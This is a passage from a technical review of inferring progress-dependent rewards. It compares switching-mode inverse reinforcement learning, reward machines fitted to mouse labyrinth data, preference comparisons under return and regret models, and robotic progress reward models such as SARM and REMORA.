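After a second move away, it falls to 0.08. The observer therefore recognises the switch only a step or two after it happens, while a reward machine would change its node as soon as the event occurs.

Zhu and colleagues fit the model by alternating between two calculations. Given the current rewards, they compute the probability of each mode at each step, using both earlier and later actions. They then solve a separate IRL problem for each mode, weighting each recorded choice by the probability that the agent was in that mode. They prove that the fitting problem splits into these separate parts, but the theorem doesn't establish whether other modes would fit equally well. Because the procedure can settle on a poor solution, they ran it from 10 random starting points.

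Researchers also have to choose the number of modes. In one experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, and the rewarded spout changed whenever a mouse had learned which one it was. Two and three modes were both reasonable under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers chose three because the modes were easier to interpret biologically. In one mode, the mice repeated successful choices and abandoned unsuccessful ones, and they were right 86% of the time. In the other two, they were right 64% and 56% of the time.

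A good reconstruction of the modes doesn't show that switching is random. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that sometimes gave up when it hit a barrier or had taken eight steps. Their model assumes that switches don't depend on place or time, but these did. The model's average probability that the agent had given up still matched the truth at each step, because the agent's later actions revealed its mode.

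In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption. In their model, SWIRL, the probability of switching depends on the agent's location, and the reward within a mode can depend on the last few locations. They simulated an agent that alternated between seeking water and going home, and could drink only once per visit. Only the versions with location-dependent switching reliably identified which mode the agent was in. To recover the rewards, the model also needed the previous location.

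If the switching probabilities in SWIRL are all zero or one and depend only on the label, the mode behaves like the node of a reward machine, apart from a delay of one step. The rewards still have a different meaning, because the agent in both switching models plans as if its current mode will last forever, while an agent with a reward machine takes future stages into account.

In the three-cell example, suppose the agent has one mode that starts on arrival at R and another that starts on arrival at L, and makes soft-optimal choices in each. A reward of 0.21 for reaching L in the first mode and 0.32 for reaching R in the second reproduces all four action probabilities of the original machine, whose rewards are 0 and 1. Under a switching model, the agent will therefore appear to want to be at L, because an agent that can't foresee the next stage has no other reason to go there. Both accounts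 fit the data perfectly, so we can choose between them only by making an assumption about how the agent plans.

Ke and colleagues applied their model to mice that wandered in an empty arena while experimenters monitored dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. The best version had five modes, and in two of them the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.40 and 0.48. Rewards that depended on the previous behaviour made predictions worse in this experiment. The researchers suspect this happened because they had merged repeated behaviours and dropped rare ones when preparing the data, so one "step" could last any length of time.

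### How much a short record can reveal

Economists have proved conditions under which hidden types and hidden states can be identified from short records of many people. The simplest case has two permanent types. Suppose half of all mice turn towards water at a junction with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and we see each mouse choose twice. Half of all turns are towards water, and 41% of the mice turn that way both times. A population in which 40% of mice have probability 0.99 and 60% have probability 0.17 gives the same two figures, so we couldn't distinguish the two populations however many mice we observed.

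A third choice distinguishes the two populations, because 36.5% of mice in the first turn towards water all three times, compared with 39.1% in the second. In general, a population of two types, each with one choice probability, has three unknowns: the two probabilities and the share of one type. Three choices give three independent figures, which determine the unknowns except for which type is which.

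*Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) extended this reasoning to agents whose circumstances change. Three periods can be enough if all types face the same transition probabilities. The observed circumstances must also take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to them differently enough. If a choice also depends directly on the previous one, six periods can be enough in a stationary model, whose rules don't change over time.

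These types never change, so they describe different demonstrators better than different stages. In *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*, Hu and Shum (2012) allow the hidden variable to change from one period to the next. They prove that four periods of data identify how the hidden and observed variables evolve together if the model is stationary, and five if it isn't. Their conditions again require the observed data to vary enough with the hidden variable. Two modes that lead to the same actions would fail this requirement, as do two nodes with the same behaviour in a reward machine.

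Both results concern the probabilities of actions and of switching between modes, and don't identify rewards. If each mode has a reward for every state and action, IRL's ambiguity applies to each mode separately, with one free value per state. The results also assume that the observer has unlimited independent records, not just one that is long enough.

An observer can test the random-switching model against the reward machine. Suppose a mouse passes the same junction twice with no labelled event in between. If its node depends only on events, the node is the same both times and the two choices are independent. If the mouse instead has a hidden mode that lasts for several steps, the two choices will tend to agree. This agreement would also make the action probabilities differ slightly after almost every history, so with enough data, the search for a reward machine would keep adding nodes,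 as it does for an agent that sometimes forgets.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have fitted reward machines and switching models to data from the same mice. In an experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021, ten thirsty mice moved freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One dead end had a water port, which gave water at most once every 90 seconds. At each location, a mouse could go left, go right, turn back or stay.

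Shehab and colleagues used 200 trajectories of 22 steps each, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow had prepared for an earlier study of rewards that change smoothly over time. They gave the water port one label, the entrance another and the remaining 125 locations a third. With at most two nodes allowed and α = 0.001, their method found a single memory. They interpret it as describing a mouse that first heads for water and, after drinking, switches to other behaviour such as exploring.

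Zhu and colleagues fitted their switching model to the same 200 trajectories and also chose two modes. In the mode they call "thirsty", the mouse takes the direct route to the port, and in the one they call "tired", it goes to the entrance and stays there. Ke and colleagues instead cut the original recordings into much longer pieces.

| | Reward machine | Random switching | SWIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
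| Source | Shehab and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Ke and colleagues |
| Data | 200 trajectories of 22 steps | The same 200 | 238 trajectories of 500 steps |
| Hidden stages | Two nodes | Thirsty, tired | Water, home, explore |
| How the number was chosen | Limit of two set in advance | Criterion that penalises extra parameters | Best fit among two to five |
| What causes a change | Labelled events | Chance | Chance, with odds that depend on location |
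| What the reward depends on | Node and next label | Mode, location and action | Mode, current and previous location |

The agreement on two stages doesn't show that the mice have only two stages, because the two-node limit rules out any larger memory. With three labels and the non-stuttering rule, there are only 27 possible two-node transition tables, and the single solution is the best of these.

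The short trajectories are also a poor test of what causes the change. The port is six steps from the entrance, so a round trip takes at least 12 steps and a 22-step record can't contain two round trips. Ashwood and colleagues had selected and aligned the trajectories to make them more alike. In a set of similar single trips, drinking, growing tired and having walked for a while all happen at about the same time.

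Zhu and colleagues found that the average probability of "thirsty" starts high and falls gradually. This decline is consistent with both random switching and a reward machine. Under a reward machine, each mouse would change abruptly when it drinks, but the average over mice would still fall gradually if they reached the port at different steps. To distinguish the two explanations, the observer would have to align the trajectories by the moment of drinking.

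In principle, 200 trajectories could be plenty. Suppose each mouse changed exactly on reaching the port, after ten steps on average, and its actions showed the change at once. A model with a constant switching probability would do best at 0.1 per step, and would give each observed switch a log-probability of

9 log 0.9 + log 0.1 = −3.25

on average, where a reward machine would predict the switch with certainty. Over 200 trajectories, the machine would lead by 650. The real gap would be smaller, because a thirsty and a tired mouse often make the same move. There are also only 4,400 recorded choices for 127 locations, about 35 per location before dividing them between two modes, and they come from just ten mice.

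To measure the gap between the two models, someone would have to fit both to the same training trajectories and compare how well they predict each next move in the held-out ones. Zhu and colleagues compared their model with the smoothly changing one, and Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL with simpler versions of itself and with a single-reward model. Neither comparison includes a reward machine. The two papers' scores can't be compared directly because they come from different trajectories. Zhu and colleagues also chose the best of their 10 runs by its score on the test data, which makes that score somewhat too favourable.

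The long recordings provide evidence against purely random switching. Ke and colleagues' model predicted held-out data better when the odds of a switch depended on location. In their full model, visits to the port consistently come near the end of a "water" period, as expected from a reward machine. In the versions where switching didn't depend on location, some "water" periods included no visit to the port.

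The same recordings also suggest that two nodes and three labels are too few. The full model used three modes, and its predictions improved further when the reward could depend on the last three or four locations. One possible reason is that a mouse exploring in the dark avoids corridors it has just searched. A machine that gives 125 locations the same label can't record which of them the mouse has visited.

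Zhu and colleagues also analysed 207 trajectories from a second group of mice, which were not thirsty. They again found two modes, but "exploring" replaced "thirsty". The water-seeking mode therefore depends on the animal's condition and not only on the labyrinth's shape. This supports the idea that a changing motive drives the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the motive changes with each drink or more gradually.

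The 90-second limit leaves the port empty for a while after a mouse drinks, and none of the three models includes this in the state. A mouse might therefore leave because it is no longer thirsty or because there is no more water, and the models can't distinguish the two. Ke and colleagues found that in the "explore" mode, a mouse at the port has a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which they attribute to the limit. If they are right, part of the apparent memory reflects the state of the port rather than the mouse's goals, and including the port's readiness in the state would remove that part from the reward.

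The limit may also provide a test. Some mice must have returned to the port too early and found it dry. A machine that reads only the label "water port" changes node on these visits just as it does after a drink, but a mouse that found no water should still be thirsty. If the recordings show when the port delivered water, comparing the next few moves after visits with and without water would show whether reaching the port or drinking, if either, changes the animal's behaviour.

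## Learning progress-dependent rewards from comparisons and progress labels

Demonstrations of the three-cell patrol can't show whether the agent values reaching L or only completing the trip. If the reward belongs to a person, such as a robot's designer, the observer can ask them to choose the better of two partial attempts, or to mark how far a robot has got in a video. These answers describe the rater's reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's, so they are more useful to an engineer than to a biologist studying mice.

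### Comparing two fragments

Suppose a rater watches two fragments of behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂, and picks the better one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices, the probability depends only on the difference in returns:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)])).

Here G(σ) is the discounted sum of the rewards in fragment σ, and β > 0 measures the rater's consistency. If β = 1 and the sums for two fragments differ by 1, the rater picks the fragment with the higher sum with probability 0.73.

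As in a task with a deadline, node shaping changes the return of a fragment of T steps only through its first and last nodes:

G′(σ) = G(σ) + γᵀφ(last node) − φ(first node).

Shaping lowers the return after the fragment by exactly γᵀφ(last node). An agent that plans ahead counts this later return, so its behaviour doesn't change. A rater who scores only the fragment leaves it out, so the rater's answers can change. If the two fragments have the same length and start in the same node, shaping changes the difference in their returns by γᵀ times the difference between the potentials of their last nodes.

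We can apply this to the original three-cell machine and its shaped versions, which produce identical behaviour. Suppose a rater compares one step from M to L with one step from M to R, both starting in u₀, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The original machine gives both steps a reward of 0, so the rater is indifferent. The machine with φ(u₁) = 1 gives 0.9 for L and 0 for R, so the rater prefers L with probability 0.71. The table gives the predictions for these values of β and γ.

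| Comparison | Original | φ(u₁) = 1 | φ(u₁) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From M in u₀: L preferred to R | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| From M in u₁: R preferred to L | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| From M in u₀: "L, M, R" preferred to "R, M, R" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In 100 answers to the first question, the original machine predicts about 50 choices of L and the machine with φ(u₁) = 1 predicts about 71, each with a standard deviation of about 5. A few dozen comparisons can therefore distinguish the two machines, which no number of demonstrations could do. The comparison in the last row can't distinguish them, because both fragments start and end in u₀.

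The observer doesn't need to know β in advance. The log-odds are 0.9βφ(u₁) for the first question and β(1 − 0.9φ(u₁)) for the second. They add up to β, so the observer can work out both the rater's consistency β and the potential φ(u₁) from them.

### Whole trajectories and equal lengths

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues show that if the rater follows this model with a known β, unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments, of every length, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. These include comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment, which is worth zero.

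Comparing only whole, infinitely long trajectories reveals less. The term γᵀφ(last node) goes to zero as T grows, and −φ(first node) cancels if both trajectories start in the same node. If the agent always starts at M, comparisons of whole patrols constrain node shaping no more than demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons cannot detect potential shaping whenever the potential is the same in every starting state. Even exact numerical scores for whole trajectories cannot detect shaping whose potential is zero at the start, which includes the shaping in all three machines in the table.

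If some trajectories start at L, where the machine begins in u₁, comparing them with trajectories from M would reveal the difference between the two potentials. But the rater would then have to judge how lucky one starting point was compared with another.

Many experiments compare fragments of equal length, so the comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward. The constant doesn't affect behaviour in a patrol that never ends, but it matters when the agent can end the task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal, but comparisons of equal-length fragments stay the same.

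One-step comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor, but combined with demonstrations they can reveal that the observer assumed the wrong value. In an earlier example, the observer assumed γ = 0.5 when the true value was 0.9 and recovered rewards of 0.33 for reaching L in u₀ and −0.06 for reaching R. Those rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, but they predict that a rater will prefer the step to L with probability 0.60, whereas a rater whose rewards follow the original machine would prefer it with probability 0.50.

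All this depends on the exact form of the rater's mistakes. The more two returns differ, the more consistently the rater picks the larger, so the error rate measures the size of the difference. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only which return is larger. For example, from M in u₀, such a rater would always choose L whether φ(u₁) was 1 or 2, so these choices would not distinguish the two values.

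### Raters who judge decisions

People may not score fragments by the rewards in them. Imagine two clips of an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal. In one it walks towards the goal for two steps, and in the other it walks away. Both returns are −2, but most viewers would prefer the clip where the agent gets closer. Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people judge by regret, the amount by which the agent's choices reduce its expected return below the best possible. In a deterministic environment, the regret of a fragment is

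V(start) − [ G(σ) + γᵀV(end) ],

where V is the value of a state under optimal behaviour. The probability of preferring a fragment has the same form as before, with negative regret in place of return.

Shaping does not change regret. It lowers V(start) by φ(first node) and γᵀV(end) by γᵀφ(last node), which cancels the change in G(σ). A rater who judges by regret therefore gives the same answers under all three machines in the table. From M, this rater prefers L with probability 0.61 in u₀ and R with probability 0.63 in u₁. Comparisons from this rater leave the same ambiguity about stages as demonstrations do.

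This is consistent with the claim by Knox and colleagues that regret-based preferences make the reward identifiable, because they call a reward identifiable if the data determine its set of optimal policies. By that standard, regret does better than return, because regret-based answers do change when adding a constant to the reward makes the agent avoid its goal. Raters who judge by regret are therefore better for an engineer who only wants a good policy, but finding out what each stage is worth requires raters who judge by return.

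To find out which model fits people better, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing those who did not seem to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

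On held-out preferences, the average loss (the negative log of the probability given to the recorded answer) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. These correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicts individual answers well. Even among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the agent in a better position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

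The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the return model when the training set was small, although both always did with large ones. The researchers had even collected some of the comparisons solely to help the return model. These results are good evidence that people consider where a clip leads. However, the participants already knew the rewards, and the game had no hidden stages.

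*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that when raters judge by regret but the observer assumes they judge by return, the observer learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is how much worse each action is than the best one, and it equals the true reward shaped with V as the potential. This shaping keeps the optimal policies, which may explain why the return model works well in practice, but the observer can't tell from the advantage which stage of the task is rewarded.

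With a reward machine, the observer can test for this mistake. Any machine with the original memory must give the same reward in u₀ for stepping right from M and for bumping into the wall at R, so a rater who judges by return is indifferent between them. For a rater who judges by regret, the bump wastes one step and loses 0.21, while the move from M wastes two steps and loses 0.45, so this rater prefers the bump with probability 0.56. About 300 comparisons would put that probability two standard errors away from 0.5.

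Raters may also respond to instruction. In 2022, Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or question design can influence which they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores this idea in three experiments and learns rewards from each under both preference models. An observer interested in stages might ask "How much has this attempt earned so far?" and avoid "Which attempt is going better?", which invites a judgement about the future.

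### Clips that start in the middle

Comparing fragments determines more about the reward function than comparing whole trajectories, but a fragment cut from the middle of a task may omit earlier progress that affects its reward. For example, a step from M to R earns a reward of 1 if the agent has already touched L and 0 if it hasn't, and a fragment that begins at M doesn't show whether the agent has touched L.

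Suppose the rater saw everything that came before each clip, but the observer fits a state-only reward. If half the clips come from each node, the rater prefers R to L with an average probability of (0.73 + 0.50)/2, or about 0.62. The observer concludes that stepping to R is always worth 0.47 more than stepping to L. An agent trained on that reward would go back and forth between M and R, never return to L, and earn the real reward at most once.

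Suppose the observer tracks the node but the rater sees only the clip. A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has touched L values the step to R at 0.5 in every clip. The observer would then find the same reward in both nodes and conclude that the reward doesn't depend on progress.

Comparing attempts from the beginning of the task avoids both errors. If two attempts of the same length begin at the same start and stop partway through, the rater sees the full history and the attempts can still end in different nodes. The attempts should be short, because the effect of the potential shrinks with γᵀ. A difference of 1 in potential changes the log-odds by 0.9 for one-step attempts but only 0.35 for ten-step attempts.

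### Reward models with memory

If the stages are unknown, the observer can train a network to learn a memory along with the reward. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses an LSTM, a network that carries information forward by updating an internal vector at each step. The network is trained on whole trajectories, each labelled with its total reward, and must infer the reward for each step.

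In one of five simulated tasks, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has first visited another zone to collect a key. The recorded state contains only the agent's position. A network without memory predicted total reward with a mean squared error of 7.76, while the best overall design with memory had an error of 0.39.

Another design predicted the totals slightly better, with an error of 0.36, but was much worse at assigning rewards to steps. Its error per step was 0.010, almost the same as the 0.011 of the network without memory and ten times that of the best design. It learned only to predict totals, and the researchers recovered its step rewards by subtracting successive predictions. Accurate totals are therefore weak evidence that a model has assigned rewards to the right steps.

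The learned memory separated "key" from "no key", but it also separated the agent's two starting areas, which don't affect the reward. Someone inspecting the memory could mistake the difference in starting area for another stage of the task. Unlike the search for the smallest reward machine, training an LSTM doesn't penalise unnecessary distinctions.

A program generated all the labels, so these experiments don't show how well the method works with human raters. Early and colleagues tested it on faulty labels by swapping some between trajectories. On nearly every measure, the best design stayed more accurate than the memoryless network was with perfect labels until they swapped at least 30% of the labels.

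*Preference Transformer* (2023) learns from real human comparisons. For each step of a fragment, a transformer produces a weight for the step's importance and a reward that can depend on earlier steps. The weighted sum of rewards replaces the return in the preference model. The method trained agents on simulated navigation, locomotion and robot manipulation. But only the product of weight and reward affects the prediction, so comparisons alone can't fully separate a large reward from a large weight. The network also processes one fragment at a time, so its rewards can't account for a key the agent collected before the fragment began unless the key is visible in the state.

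### Labelling progress in robotics

Much recent work on robots avoids inferring the stages by asking people to label them. A progress reward model takes images of a robot and estimates how much of the task it has completed, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models and describes progress as a hidden state that depends on history. Repeated steps can look alike, as in the HIDE robot tasks, and a short window of recent images doesn't help tell them apart if the earlier step lies outside it.

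The survey recommends keeping a compact memory of which subgoals are complete, pending or undone. A node of a reward machine is a memory of this kind. Some models in the survey combine several types of label, such as Robometer, which learns from progress labels, success labels and comparisons between trajectories.

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a progress model for folding T-shirts. Many earlier models used elapsed time as the label, so a frame halfway through a video was labeled 0.5. But flattening a crumpled shirt can take a few movements or many, so a fully flattened shirt could be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

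The researchers instead divided the task into a fixed list of subtasks, and annotators marked where each one began and ended. If subtask k takes a share αₖ of the total time on average, a frame that is a fraction τ of the way through it gets the label

y = α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁ + αₖτ.

If grasping takes 10% of the time on average and flattening takes 50%, a frame halfway through flattening gets a progress label of 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, however long flattening took in that video. One network estimates the current stage from recent images and joint positions, and another estimates progress within that stage.

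To train the robot, Chen and colleagues used the predicted change in progress to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations to imitate. Segments where predicted progress clearly rose got full weight, those where it rose slightly got partial weight, and those where it fell got none. They tested each policy 12 times starting from a flattened shirt and 12 times from a crumpled one.

| Training method | Flattened shirt | Crumpled shirt |
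|---|---|---|
| Imitate all demonstrations | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitate only those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weight by ReWiND, an earlier progress model | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weight by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The advantage over plain imitation is large. The evidence that SARM is better than ReWiND is weaker, because chance would produce a gap as large as 8 to 3 about one time in ten even if the policies were equally good. SARM was also better at judging finished robot attempts, correctly classifying 35 of 36 as successful, partly successful or failed, compared with 27 for ReWiND.

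### What a progress score can and can't reward

A progress score acts like a potential on stages. Without discounting, the changes in progress over an attempt add up to the final score minus the initial one, so a robot rewarded for these changes earns the same total whether it goes straight to the goal or makes a mistake and recovers. The person who designs the labels chooses how to divide reward between stages. This is enough for training a robot, but the labels don't show how a demonstrator divides reward, which is what IRL is meant to recover.

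Such a score also requires a task that ends. In the three-cell patrol, we might score u₀ as 0, u₁ as 0.5, and reaching R as 1. But reaching R puts the robot back in u₀, so the score has to return to 0. If the reward includes this drop, every complete round earns a total of zero. If the designer leaves the drop out, they have added a reward for finishing that isn't a difference in progress.

Weighting demonstrations by progress can also keep a robot from learning to correct its mistakes. Sometimes a robot has to undo a bad fold before it can make a good one. If the model scores the undoing as lost progress, that segment gets no weight and the robot doesn't learn from it.

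### Mistakes and recovery

Chen and colleagues left out demonstrations with serious mistakes or missing subtasks. To teach the model what losing progress looks like, they played parts of successful videos backwards. Without these reversed clips, the model classified fewer attempts correctly (30 of 36). But the clips don't accurately show some failures, such as dropping an object, which looks different from a successful lift played backwards.

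Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, recorded real mistakes. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours, of robots handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages and any errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Only 263 episodes include a mistake, 245 of them in the bottle task. Every episode ends in success, so the data include recoveries but no final failures.

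In their labels, progress rises steadily within a stage, falls during an error, and then rises fast enough to reach the stage's usual final value by its last frame. Suppose a 100-frame stage covers progress from 0.2 to 0.6, and an error lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. Progress reaches 0.36 before the error, falls to 0.28 during it, and then rises twice as fast as before. The size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work it undoes. A reward machine could instead return to an earlier node as soon as the robot drops the bottle.

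Their model, REMORA, updates a small visual memory with each frame and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If the distribution has similar peaks at 0.2 and 0.7, its average would be near 0.45, which may match neither stage, so REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. The researchers compared it with versions that use four frames from a fixed window, a version that takes the median of the predicted distribution, and SARM trained on the same labels.

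| Model | Mean error, parcels | Mean error, bottles | Rank correlation, bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four frames over 0.1 seconds | 0.0149 | – | – |
| Four frames over 1 second | 0.0120 | – | – |
| Four frames over 3 seconds | 0.0114 | – | – |
| REMORA | 0.0110 | 0.0331 | 0.959 |
| REMORA with median | 0.0109 | 0.0604 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 0.0177 | 0.0347 | 0.978 |

Longer windows helped, but the recurrent memory reduced the error by only 3% compared with the three-second window. Wang and colleagues made this comparison only on parcels, where one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake, so it provides little evidence on whether memory helps after mistakes. Picking a peak made a large difference on bottles, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes. SARM was slightly less accurate there but better at ordering the moments of an episode.

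### Who decides what the stages are

The annotation protocol serves the same purpose as the search for a progress memory in IRL. SARM's protocol assumes that every shirt goes through the same subtasks in the same order, and annotators discard any video that departs from this sequence. ReSTEP's parcel task is more flexible. If a parcel's label already faces up, the robot can skip turning it over, and the episode starts with credit for that stage.

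Some tasks have only a partial order. For example, someone laying a table can put down the fork and the knife in either order. If n subtasks can happen in any order, a memory of which ones are complete needs 2ⁿ nodes, compared with n + 1 for a fixed sequence, so five subtasks need 32 nodes instead of 6. *RoboLongR* (2026) allows for partial orders by recording which stages are prerequisites for others. It pretrains its reward model on 88 simulated tasks and evaluates it on 18 separate long tasks, with 20 demonstrations of each for labelling the stages.

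*Grana* (2026) replaces a fixed list of stages with descriptions in ordinary language. Its model identifies the unfinished subtask, estimates progress within it and adds credit for the subtasks already completed. After pretraining on 200 mostly short tasks, the model could predict rewards for unseen tasks. *Grana* also adapts the pretrained model to five long tasks.

Researchers also disagree about how much credit each stage should get. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) argues that labels based on a few hand-picked frames are subjective and inconsistent between tasks. Its method uses a vision-language model to divide videos into subtasks and assigns a weighted credit to each action. People then check and adjust labels, including those for the benchmark's 19,618 frames. This makes the credits more consistent, but someone still has to choose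 the weights. SARM weights each stage by its average duration, so a slow but trivial stage counts for more than a quick and difficult one.

*RARM* (2026) uses no stage labels and instead compares the robot's images with a single successful demonstration. The paper warns that progress models can give high scores to states that look right but are physically wrong. A reference video can't prevent this if the missing step leaves no visible trace. For example, a robot that never pressed a required switch may produce the same final images as one that did.
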